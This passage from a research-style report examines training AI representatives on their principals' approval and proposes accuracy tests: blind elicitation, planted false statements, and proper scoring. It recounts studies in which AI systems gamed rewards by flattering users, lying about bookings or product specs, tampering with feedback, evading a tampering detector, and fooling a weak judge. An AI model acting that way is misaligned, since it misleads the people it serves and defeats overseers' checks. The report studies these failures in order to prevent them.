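The proof assumes unlimited feedback, and it doesn't establish that the policy that looks best will differ from the policy that is best. In this theory, the two are the same if the person reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system chooses its actions. To meet that condition, a parent would need to know how often their representative resorts to vague statements and how committees interpret them, which they can't learn by reading the draft closely.

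### Signals that could push back

Parents can correct a statement after confirming it, and a developer could count each correction against the representative. This discourages false statements but can make vague ones more attractive. In the worked example, 90 of every 1,000 specific statements are false but confirmed. If parents later correct half of these, and each correction cancels the statement's reward, the average reward for a specific statement falls from 0.72 to 0.675. The vague statements contain nothing false, so their average stays at 0.95. To remove this advantage, parents would have to withdraw about 29% of their confirmations of vague statements. They might do so if the platform told them how the committee had read those statements.

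Corrections that supply what was missing, such as "you left out the list of harmful services", favour specific statements. But few Habermolt users revised an opinion. Editing an agent's memory leaves its earlier opinions unchanged, so users have to fix the same mistake in each past debate. Low and colleagues point out that this takes more work the more active the agent has been.

Developers can also reward other qualities alongside approval. The Meta researchers who trained a chatbot on predicted hearts rewarded helpfulness and safety too, and the chatbot lost little helpfulness as long as hearts carried a small weight. Han and colleagues found that hearts mostly went together with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request, even if it is right to decline, and filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped. A representative's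 honest "I don't have a clear position on this" might be similarly unpopular.

Other safeguards can make the problem harder to see. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of it, the chatbot still encouraged harmful plans in the therapy setting, yet it scored better on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Filtering out false stance statements could likewise leave vague ones as the easiest way to win approval.

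Cursor tracked how often its programming model made risky edits and found that the model was avoiding them. A developer of AI representatives could similarly track the share of their statements that are vague, but would first have to decide to measure vagueness, because the reward alone would not reveal the problem.

Wu shows that a rising reward can be misleading. Wu trained models to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in between 0% and 50% of the examples. Each model then scored up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and picked the highest-scoring one. A model trained on the unaltered examples evaluated the picks. With half of the examples swapped, the training data contained no information about people's preferences, and the picks were no better than random ones. Yet the scores that the corrupted model gave its own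 picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always higher than the first, even if the scores are meaningless.

Smaller amounts of corruption are easy to miss. With 10% of the examples swapped, the models' accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point. Swapping 16% of the examples for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the margin by which it preferred the better response. The damage was much greater when Wu swapped the examples in which the two responses were closest in quality, where people are also most likely to overlook a swap. The experiment shows that a predicted confirmation rate could climb for months while the statements got no better, but it can't show whether the chosen responses were accurate, because Wu's judge was itself a model of people's preferences.

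### No direct test

No published study appears to have trained a representative on its principal's confirmations and measured its accuracy separately. *From Delegates to Trustees* notes that researchers usually score AI representatives against people's survey answers. This measures accuracy, but the representatives are not trained on approval. Wen, Williams and their colleagues did train models on approval or imitations of it, but those models answered questions, wrote programs and gave advice rather than representing people. Fell compared agents' ratings with their accuracy, but the agents did not learn from the ratings.

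The premise with the least direct support is that principals confirm vague statements about their own views more often than accurate, specific ones. The calculation assumes that parents confirm 95% of vague statements and 90% of accurate, specific ones. If real parents confirmed vague statements less often than all specific ones, accurate or not (72% in the calculation), and this held for every vague phrasing, training on confirmations would make their representatives more specific.

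## Testing accuracy without asking for approval

To find out whether principals confirm vague statements more readily than accurate ones, a developer needs a measure of accuracy that doesn't come from confirmations. Several tests can provide one. Most compare the representative's statements with answers or choices that the principal gives separately. One instead asks the principal to approve statements that the developer already knows are wrong.

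### Asking before showing

Blind elicitation means asking the principal for their view before they see the representative's version of it. For the parent, it could work as follows:

1. The developer picks, at random, a recent statement that the parent hasn't read.
2. The parent answers the committee's question by choosing the full ban, the Senate's narrower version or no new law, and gives a reason.
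3. A reader who hasn't seen the parent's answer marks which option the representative's statement supports, or marks "can't tell".
4. The developer compares the two.

A wrong statement won't match the parent's answer, and a vague one produces a result of "can't tell". The parent answers without having read the statement, so the statement can't influence the answer.

A test of accuracy should compare the reasons for a choice as well as the choice itself. One of Fell's participants opposed an energy proposal because, without fail-safes, a sick child might not be able to keep warm. The agent supported the proposal but wanted strong safeguards. It got the vote wrong but came close on the underlying concern, so a test that compared only one of these would miss part of the result. The strength of each view matters too. Milder disagreements were common, but an agent and its principal held strong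 opposing views only once.

Blind elicitation takes up time the representative is supposed to save, so a developer can use it only on a sample of statements. It also works poorly once the parent has read earlier statements on the same topic, because those may have shaped the parent's answer. In that case, the developer should use an answer the parent gave before reading any of them.

### Picking one's own statement from several

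The parent could also look at four anonymous statements about the ban and pick the one that best describes their view. The representative wrote one of them for the parent. The other three come from representatives of people who gave different answers in blind elicitation. A parent who guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If parents recognise their own statement with probability *a* and otherwise guess, then

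share of correct picks = *a* + (1 − *a*) / 4.

If 70% of parents pick correctly, *a* is 60%.

Asking users to find their own opinion in a list detects generic statements, so it measures whether an opinion accurately represents that user in particular. In the Habermolt debate where 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, users might have confirmed their own opinion without being able to pick it out from the others.

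A parent might recognise a statement by a detail such as the football team's group chat, or choose the most flattering one. The developer should therefore remove personal details and compliments from all four statements. The parent may also pick the least bad statement when all four are poor, so the list needs a "none of these" option.

### Questions that force a trade-off

A parent can approve of both safety and freedom, but has to reveal more about their priorities when getting more of one means giving up some of the other. The developer can ask the parent and the representative to fill in the same form separately, as in the budget task that Anthis and colleagues adopted. Asking for numbers can also reveal a default answer that would be hidden in prose. In one of Fell's scenarios where the answer was a number, people's answers varied widely, but the agents' clustered at or near the middle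 of the scale.

Trade-offs can also be harder to predict than opinions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had language models imitate each person. Interviews and surveys greatly improved predictions of people's survey answers, but not of their choices in five games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in the games was 0.29 for simulations with both interviews and survey answers, 0.27 for those with only demographic details, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice. A representative might likewise predict its principal's opinions well without being able to predict what the principal would give up for them.

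Forced choices can also make a view look more precise than it is. An undecided parent who has to divide 100 points may divide them differently next week. The developer can offer an "undecided" option or repeat the question later.

### Having a stranger predict the principal

This test comes closest to the definition of accuracy, which depends on what a reader can tell from a statement. A stranger reads only the statement and predicts how the parent would answer several questions, such as whether they would accept a ban that exempted private messaging. A second stranger predicts the same answers from opinion polls alone. The developer compares the predictions with the parent's blind answers. If the statement doesn't improve the predictions, a reader can't learn more about the parent from it than from the polls.

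Asking about exceptions to the ban, as well as the ban itself, can show that a representative has reported the right position but the wrong reason for it, as in the earlier example of the football team's group chat.

Medical researchers use a similar procedure to study surrogates, the people who make decisions for patients too ill to decide. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients stated which treatments they would want in imagined scenarios, most of which involved life-or-death decisions, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers.

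Talking about values beforehand doesn't always help. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* describes a trial in which older women discussed their values with the people who might have to decide for them. In 27 of 30 imagined situations, these pairs agreed no more often than pairs who hadn't had the discussion. With only 30 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that a statement about the parent's values may be a poor guide to how the parent would vote.

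A developer could save money by using a language model as the stranger. But if the same model wrote the statement, it may fill gaps in it with the assumptions it made when writing, and the statement may then seem clearer than a committee would find it. The developer should check some of the model's predictions against those of human readers.

### Inserting statements known to be wrong

The diagnostic value *D* depends on how often principals confirm wrong statements. A developer can measure this by collecting the parent's blind answers and later adding statements that contradict those answers to the ordinary drafts. The mix should also include statements that match the blind answers, to show how often the parent confirms accurate ones.

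The test needs topics on which the parent has a view. Hall and colleagues had to discard 36 of their 320 altered answers because participants had rated those statements neutral, and reversing a neutral answer changes nothing. The errors should also resemble the representative's own, such as a missing condition or an exaggerated opinion, rather than outright reversals.

Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose each statement gives the parent some sense of how well it fits, and the parent confirms it if that sense is strong enough. Accurate statements feel like a better fit on average, but the feelings vary, and the two sets overlap. The theory's simplest version assumes that both sets follow bell curves of the same width. Let *H* be the share of accurate statements that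 the parent confirms and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2,

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The discrimination score *d*′ is the distance between the two curves. The threshold *c* is negative when the parent leans towards confirming. In the worked example, *H* is 90% and *F* is 30%, so *d*′ = 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8.

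| Parent | Accurate statements confirmed | Wrong statements confirmed | *d*′ | *c* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| More lenient | 95% | 44% | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Stricter | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Confirms almost everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 | 1.0 |

The lenient and strict parents are equally good at telling accurate statements from wrong ones, but the strict parent's confirmation provides evidence over three times as strong. The committee therefore needs *D*, while *d*′ and *c* help the developer find out what has gone wrong. If *d*′ falls, the drafts have become harder to judge or the parent is paying less attention. If only *c* falls, the parent has become more lenient, and making it easier to reject a draft might help.

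The developer can also use *H* and *F* to estimate how many of the representative's specific statements are accurate:

share accurate = (confirmation rate − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

With the 72% confirmation rate from the worked example, this gives (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%, which is correct. If *H* and *F* are equal, confirmations provide no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero.

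Small samples make *F* uncertain. The margin of error at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 · √(*F*(1 − *F*) / *n*) for *n* wrong statements. If *F* is about 30%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 81 wrong statements. Even then, *F* could be from 20% to 40%, which puts the estimated share of accurate statements between 74% and 64%. A margin of 5 points would require 323 wrong statements.

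A parent who saw one wrong statement a week would need more than a year and a half to see 81, so the developer has to pool results across users. Pooling hides differences between people. An average of 30% could mean that every parent confirms three in ten wrong statements, or that three in ten parents confirm all of them and the rest confirm none. Showing each parent two wrong statements would help distinguish these cases, because 9% of parents would confirm both in the first case and 30% in the second.

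In their first experiment, Strandberg and colleagues reversed two of each participant's answers. Participants accepted 51.6% of the reversed answers. If everyone had been equally likely to miss each one, about 27% of participants would have accepted both, but 32% did. People seem to have differed in how carefully they checked, though many caught one reversal and missed the other.

The method also assumes that the inserted errors are as easy to spot as the representative's real ones. In the worked example, if parents confirm 30% of inserted errors but 60% of real ones, the developer will believe that 70% of the representative's statements are accurate when only 40% are.

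### Consent and the risk of planting views

Strandberg and colleagues found that showing people false versions of their opinions can change those opinions. A week later, the researchers had not yet told participants that some of their answers had been reversed. Of the reversed answers that participants had accepted, 41% were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original view. The figure was 10% for reversals they had corrected and 12% for answers that the researchers had not changed.

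A developer should therefore tell the parent that a statement was wrong as soon as the parent has responded to it, and show it beside the parent's own earlier answer. Hall and colleagues did something similar when they showed participants the paper slip that had reversed their answers. The developer should also keep the wrong statement out of the representative's memory and training data, and out of anything the committee sees, even if the parent confirmed it.

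Specific corrections seem to reduce false memories and beliefs. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed people invented news stories about COVID-19, then explained which were false. When they followed up 1,547 people a week later, false memories of the stories and belief in them had declined. They warn that a debriefing usually has to refute the particular claims people saw. In *Unringing the bell*, very few participants still reported a false memory or belief three days after a debriefing. Neither study tested false statements about people's political opinions, and in both, some participants didn't return for the follow-up.

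Consent is difficult to get because the test doesn't work if parents already know which statements are false. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends "authorized deception", in which participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them about some features of a study. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* suggests telling people which part of the study may contain deception and promising honesty about the rest. A developer could tell parents that a few drafts will deliberately misstate their views, that it will identify each one immediately after they review it, and that everything else the platform tells them is true.

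People who know about the deception may try to guess where it is. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* warns that this could affect the results unpredictably, and that the knowledge could make some participants anxious. A parent hunting for planted errors would probably read more carefully than usual, so the test would underestimate how many errors parents normally miss. The effect might be small, since general warnings about misinformation did not change how people responded to the invented stories in Greene and Murphy's original study. If the platform always inserts a few errors and tells parents so, the extra care becomes part of normal use, and the test correctly measures how many errors parents miss.

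### What to compare a score with

Suppose readers of the representative's statements predict 72% of the parent's answers correctly. Whether that is good depends on how often the parent gives the same answers when asked again and how often guesses based on the average person would be correct.

Park and colleagues measured both. They gave participants the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and asked the same questions again two weeks later. They first released the study in 2024 and have since updated it with simulations that run on Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below shows how far each method gets from the average guess to people's own consistency:

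(score − average guess) / (retest − average guess).

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

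*Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the study's well-known figure of 85% meant 85% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. Simulations from demographic details scored about 70% on the same measure. Dividing only by people's consistency makes weak predictions look good. On the updated figures, the interview simulation would score 87%, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75% with no knowledge of the person.

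A person's consistency on retest is a benchmark that a representative can exceed without cheating. Suppose a parent leans against the ban and says so 80% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a representative that always reports opposition will match 80% of their answers. The retest also has to be blind, because a parent who reads the representative's statement before answering again may repeat it.

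A good interview helps, and it may not need to be long. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, the interview simulation still matched 67.1% of answers. The full interviews directly answered about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to roughly four in ten more. For the rest, the model had to rely largely on general information about people.

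### Where digital twins go wrong

In the digital twin study mentioned earlier (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies. They compared 1,784 of these people with their twins on 164 outcomes, ranging from sharing news articles to applying for jobs.

Even with no information about the person, the same language model was almost as accurate as the twins (0.734 against 0.748). Personal details did more to help the model tell people apart. The average correlation between people's answers and the model's was 0.08 with no information, 0.15 with demographic details and 0.20 with all the information.

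An example from the paper shows how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics answers 3 for both. Twins with full information answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order. The twins would be more useful to a committee that wants to know who feels more strongly, but not to one that needs each person's exact position, so a developer should report both correlation and accuracy.

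Peng and colleagues identified five distortions, each of which suggests a check for AI representatives.

| Distortion | What the twins did | Check for representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | Compare the spread of statements with the spread of principals' blind answers |
| Stereotyping | Their answers were closer to those of a model that knew only demographics than to the person's own | Compare each statement with one based on demographics alone |
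| Uneven representation | They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics | Report accuracy separately for each group |
| Ideological bias | They were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring by algorithm | See whether errors lean in the same direction |
| Excessive rationality | They tended to know every correct answer on factual questions that people got wrong | Look for knowledge the principal never showed |

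Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where some answers look more respectable than others. An AI representative in a policy debate would face many questions of both kinds.

Park and colleagues got better results. Their simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. Simulations built from demographic details agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the simulation without that information 75% of the time. The fuller simulations roughly halved most of the measured distortions, though not the excessive rationality.

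The two studies used different models, questions and personal information, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. They also worry that well-known surveys and experiments are in language models' training data. Their twins reproduced the result of a textbook experiment on people's tendency to accept a preselected option, but not the result of a new version of it. A committee's question will often be new, so a developer should test representatives on new questions.

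Retests help interpret the differences in accuracy between groups. In the updated study by Park and colleagues, the fuller simulations' accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between education groups and 2.6 between income groups, while people's own consistency differed by 3.5 and 3.9 points. A representative may therefore seem less accurate for one group because that group's answers change more often. But neither study trained its simulations on people's approval, so the results show how well models can imitate survey answers, not whether learning from confirmations would make them better or worse.

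### Habermolt's misrepresentation judge

Habermolt's weekly email leads with the action that a language model judge rates most likely to misrepresent the user. This is sensible because someone who checks only one action a week should check the most doubtful one.

But the judge relies on the agent's own notes, which may be wrong. Suppose the parent said in the interview that something had to be done about these apps, and the agent noted "supports banning social media for children".

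| Note in memory | Opinion the agent submits | Judge's likely verdict | Is the opinion accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes a blanket ban (correct) | Opposes the ban | Low risk | Yes |
| Opposes a blanket ban (correct) | Supports the ban | High risk | No |
| Supports a ban (wrong) | Supports the ban | Low risk | No |
| Supports a ban (wrong) | Opposes the ban | High risk | Yes |

When a note in memory is wrong, the judge passes the false opinion and flags the accurate one. Comparing opinions with the interview transcript would catch some of these errors, since the parent never mentioned a ban. The comparison would not help if the interview did not cover the topic or the parent has since changed their mind.

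The judge also picks the worst cases, so corrections to them can't show how common errors are. The platform could add one randomly chosen opinion to each email and use blind elicitation on it, which would test the memory as well as the opinion.

Low and colleagues suggest dividing the memory into entries, so that users can trace which opinions each entry shaped. If the parent's blind answer contradicted the note about banning social media, the platform could then find every other debate in which the agent had relied on that note.

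## Keeping confirmations out of the reward

A developer can use a parent's confirmation to decide whether the representative may use a statement in the parent's name, without also using it to train the representative. The training can instead rely only on answers that the parent gives without seeing a draft.

Suppose the representative covers 100 questions a year. For each one, it writes a draft and records a prediction of the parent's answer. The platform then picks ten questions at random, hides their drafts, asks the parent for their own view on each and sends those views to the committee. The representative learns from how close its predictions came. On the other 90, the parent reviews the drafts as usual. Confirmed drafts go to the committee and rejected ones don't, but the representative learns nothing from either response. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering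 Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, mention an earlier design with a similar division, the counterfactual oracle, which either shows an output to a human supervisor or uses it for training, never both.

Rejections have to stay out of the learning too. If the representative were penalized for rejections but not rewarded for confirmations, it would still do better by writing statements that nobody rejects. In the worked example, parents reject 28% of specific statements and 5% of vague ones, so the penalty would favor vague ones.

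The random draw should cover all questions, including those on which the parent rejected a draft or the representative stayed silent. If the developer checked only confirmed specific statements, 87.5% would be accurate, while the true share is 70%. The developer should also draw the sample after the representative has committed to its draft and prediction. Otherwise the representative could learn to be accurate on the ten sampled questions and agreeable on the other 90.

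The representative learns more slowly because ten blind answers a year replace 100 confirmations. A developer would have to pool answers from many principals, which teaches the representative more about representing people in general than about representing this parent. The developer has to run the system but also benefits from good scores, so an outside auditor could hold the blind answers.

### How approval gets back in

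Confirmations can still influence the representative by other routes after the developer removes them from the training code. For instance, the representative might save the note "prefers balanced wording" to its memory after an approval. The developer can forbid notes about approvals and require every note to quote something the parent said. A parent who does prefer short, balanced sentences then has to say so. The representative could still get round the rule by quoting a casual "fine, that's balanced" as if it were an opinion. Preventing such notes is better than correcting them later, because corrections to saved notes only partly undid their influence in the PASB experiments.

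Choosing between versions is another route, and Shapira and colleagues prove how strong it can be. Let *g* measure a trait, and let *U* be the share of candidates that score no higher than a given one. If someone draws *N* candidates at random and keeps the highest-scoring, the average of the trait changes by

*N* · Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)).

Their theorem concerns responses, but the same calculation works for versions of a representative. Suppose the developer tests five new versions a month and keeps the one with the highest confirmation rate. In the current version, 20% of statements are vague, and the shares for the new versions are spread evenly between 10% and 30%. If the vaguer version always gets more confirmations, the formula gives an average increase of 6.7 percentage points. After six such months, 60% of statements would be vague, even though nobody had trained a model on confirmations.

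Business measures can have the same effect. A product team that never looks at confirmations may still keep whichever version has the fewest cancelled subscriptions. If parents cancel less often when their representative flatters them, the team selects for flattery.

The people who approve releases could choose versions by their scores on blind answers, and treat a fall in approval only as a reason to investigate. This has a commercial cost, because the more accurate version may be less popular. When Röttger and colleagues made AI paragraphs more faithful to their writers' views, the writers liked them less. Repeated selection can also make the blind test less reliable, because a version may win just by happening to suit the questions. Each comparison therefore needs new questions.

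### Scoring predictions

Learning from blind answers requires a rule for turning predictions into rewards. Let *p* be the representative's stated probability that the parent opposes the ban, and let *x* be 1 if the parent's blind answer opposes it and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (*p* − *x*)². Lower scores are better, so the reward can be

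*R* = 1 − (*p* − *x*)².

Suppose the representative actually believes that the chance is *q*. Its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term doesn't depend on what the representative states. The first is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so stating its real belief maximises the expected reward. Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. For a representative that believes the chance is 70%, the expected rewards are:

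| Stated probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Simpler rules can lack this property. If the reward were the probability the representative gave to the parent's actual answer, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4*p*, and the representative would do best by claiming certainty.

A representative could predict the parent's vote accurately and still write a vague statement about a sensible balance. The developer can prevent this by scoring the probability that a reader assigns to the parent's vote after seeing only the statement. If the representative is 90% sure that the parent opposes the ban, a vague statement that leaves the reader at 50% scores 0.75 on average, and a clear one that brings the reader to 90% scores 0.91.

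### When the representative can influence the answer

The derivation treated *q* as fixed. If the representative can change the parent's mind, it can also raise its reward by making the parent easier to predict. An honest forecast earns 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is 0.75 when the parent is evenly divided and 0.91 when the representative has pushed *q* to 90%.

If the parent sees the forecast before answering, an accurate forecast may not score best. Suppose a forecast of *p* makes their chance of opposing the ban 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 50% is then the only accurate one, because it leaves the chance at 50%, and it scores 0.75 on average. A forecast of 100% leaves the chance at 80% and a forecast of 0% leaves it at 20%, but both score 0.80 on average, so the representative does better by announcing either extreme.

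Hiding the forecast and the draft prevents this, but the representative can still influence the parent through the interview. For example, asking about children's mental health can move the parent towards the ban before the blind question is asked. The committee should therefore word the question, and someone other than the representative should ask it. As with confirmations, the developer should base the reward for each prediction only on the answer to that question and avoid selecting versions by their scores over several months, so that the representative gains nothing by simplifying the parent's opinions.

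A representative can also score well by repeating opinion polls, so the developer should subtract the score that a forecast based only on polls would have received. This requires good polls as well as readers and blind answers, all of which cost money.

### Decoupled approval

Some developers may want to keep training a representative on approval but stop it from interfering with that approval. Uesato and colleagues designed an algorithm for this purpose. They illustrate the problem with a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied, and learns to change the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

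Their method, decoupled approval, makes the system act on one choice and ask about another. In its simplest version, each step works as follows:

1. The system observes the situation *s*.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy π, an action *a* to carry out and an action *k* to ask about.
3. It carries out *a*, which may interfere with the feedback.
4. It receives the person's approval of *k*, including any interference.
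5. It changes its weights in the direction *d* · ∇log π(*k* | *s*), where *d* is the approval it received.

Ordinary learning from approval uses the same action for both purposes. An action that inflates the feedback therefore gets credit for the inflated score.

Suppose a representative can send drafts for review in the morning or late at night. The parent's real approval is 0.7 for morning requests and 0.6 for late ones, but the parent is tired at night and adds 0.2 to any rating given then. Under ordinary learning, late requests score 0.8 and morning requests 0.7, so the representative learns to write at night. Under decoupled approval, it chooses which practice to ask about separately from when to ask. If it starts by writing at night half the time, tiredness raises the average rating of both practices by 0.1. Morning requests then score 0.8 and late ones 0.7, so it learns to write in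 the morning.

The proof follows the same reasoning. The received approval is *d* = δ + *c*, where δ is the person's real approval of *k* and *c* is the interference. Since *c* depends on *a*, and the system drew *a* and *k* independently, the interference contributes E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)] to the average change in the weights. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so interference makes learning noisier but doesn't affect the average change.

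Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The agent's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average apple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
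| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped detection. The results come from only two training runs per method, and another network gave the approval instead of a person.

The guarantee holds only if the person's approval is accurate, including about long-term consequences, and the interference adds the same amount whatever the system asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider the second condition too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise approval specifically for themselves. Flattery in a draft is probably one such action, because the parent can't judge the draft without reading the compliment.

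The method also doesn't help when a parent sincerely prefers vague statements. It recovers the real approval δ, so if δ is 0.95 for vague statements and 0.72 for specific ones, the representative learns to be vague even though no tampering has occurred and the algorithm is working as intended. Using the method also requires asking parents to judge things that never happened, which Uesato and colleagues expect to be harder than judging things that did.

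### A penalty for vagueness

If the problem is what people approve of, a developer can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. On questions where the user holds a false belief, the corrected reward is *r* − λ*A*, where *A* is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't.

The size of the penalty λ follows from their formula for training, which multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β*r*). Let *m*₁ be the average of this factor among agreeing responses and *m*₀ its average among the others. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀, and the penalty multiplies them by e^(−βλ). The two effects cancel when

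λ = (1/β) · ln(*m*₁/*m*₀).

If training would have made agreement rarer anyway, λ is zero. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the original model, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced (their Theorem 6).

A representative can't use this penalty unchanged. Its job is to report what its principal thinks, so a penalty for agreeing would reward it for contradicting that principal. The theorem applies only where the user is wrong, and a parent can hardly be wrong about whether they oppose a ban.

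But the algebra works for any trait that a statement either has or lacks, including vagueness. In the earlier example, 20% of the original model's statements were vague, and the rewards were 0.95 for vague statements and 0.75 for specific ones. The formula gives λ = 0.20 at every level of optimisation pressure. Under strong pressure (β = 20), the share of vague statements rose to 93% without the penalty but stays at 20% with it.

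That 20% includes some statements that should be vague, because some parents are undecided. The developer should therefore apply the penalty only to questions on which the parent's blind answer was definite, which are the counterpart of questions with a false belief. A similar penalty could cover flattery, for example by lowering the representative's reward whenever it gives the parent credit that the interview doesn't support.

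The developer would need a program that recognises vagueness, and would have to keep checking its judgments against those of human readers. Shapira and colleagues warn that a system trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes, much as the apple-collecting agent did. For example, a representative could write, "I support a threshold of 15 with proportionate exemptions under a clear statutory framework." The number and the legal vocabulary look specific, but the sentence leaves open which services under-15s could use. Calculating λ separately for every question takes too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all of them. A single penalty keeps average vagueness down but lets it rise on some questions if it falls on others. They haven't tested their minimal correction in training, though they cite earlier work in which cruder penalties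 reduced sycophancy.

### Feedback after the consequences

Parents might judge vague statements differently if they knew how the committee had interpreted them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. They argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence that guess. In their method, hindsight simulation, the user first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution, and the user rates the chatbot after seeing it.

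Researchers trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users. When the users gave ratings immediately, satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Both satisfaction and real value rose when the users gave ratings in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of a trained chatbot. They gave a score of −1 for a purchase that missed the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option.

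| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A manager who looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

For the parent, hindsight would be a message such as "the committee could not tell whether you support the ban" or "the committee counted you as a supporter". The platform can get this information from the committee afterwards or from a simulated reader beforehand. If enough parents then rejected "a sensible balance", training would stop favouring it.

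The shopping result doesn't fully carry over. Hindsight simulation works because a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it. Even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to distort its advice, as long as the simulation ignores that advice. But the effect of a stance statement depends on how a reader interprets it, so the simulated reader has to read what the representative wrote. The representative could then learn phrases that the simulated reader interprets well but a human committee doesn't, so human readers would have to check a sample.

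A parent asked whether they are satisfied may mark down an accurate statement because the committee understood it but still voted for the ban. Asking "Did the committee understand your view?" avoids some of this. The committee also has to report how it interpreted each statement, which is extra work and may reveal its deliberations. Real outcomes can take months, and the parent may have changed their mind by then.

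### Confessions

A developer can ask the representative to report separately on its own shortcomings instead of correcting the reward for statements. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training such reports. After the model answers, it is instructed to list what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties. A judge model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

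OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it in 4.4% of cases. In another experiment, the company deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

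*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so that tricking the judge has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can easily prove that it cheated by showing how. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, honesty has the higher expected reward.

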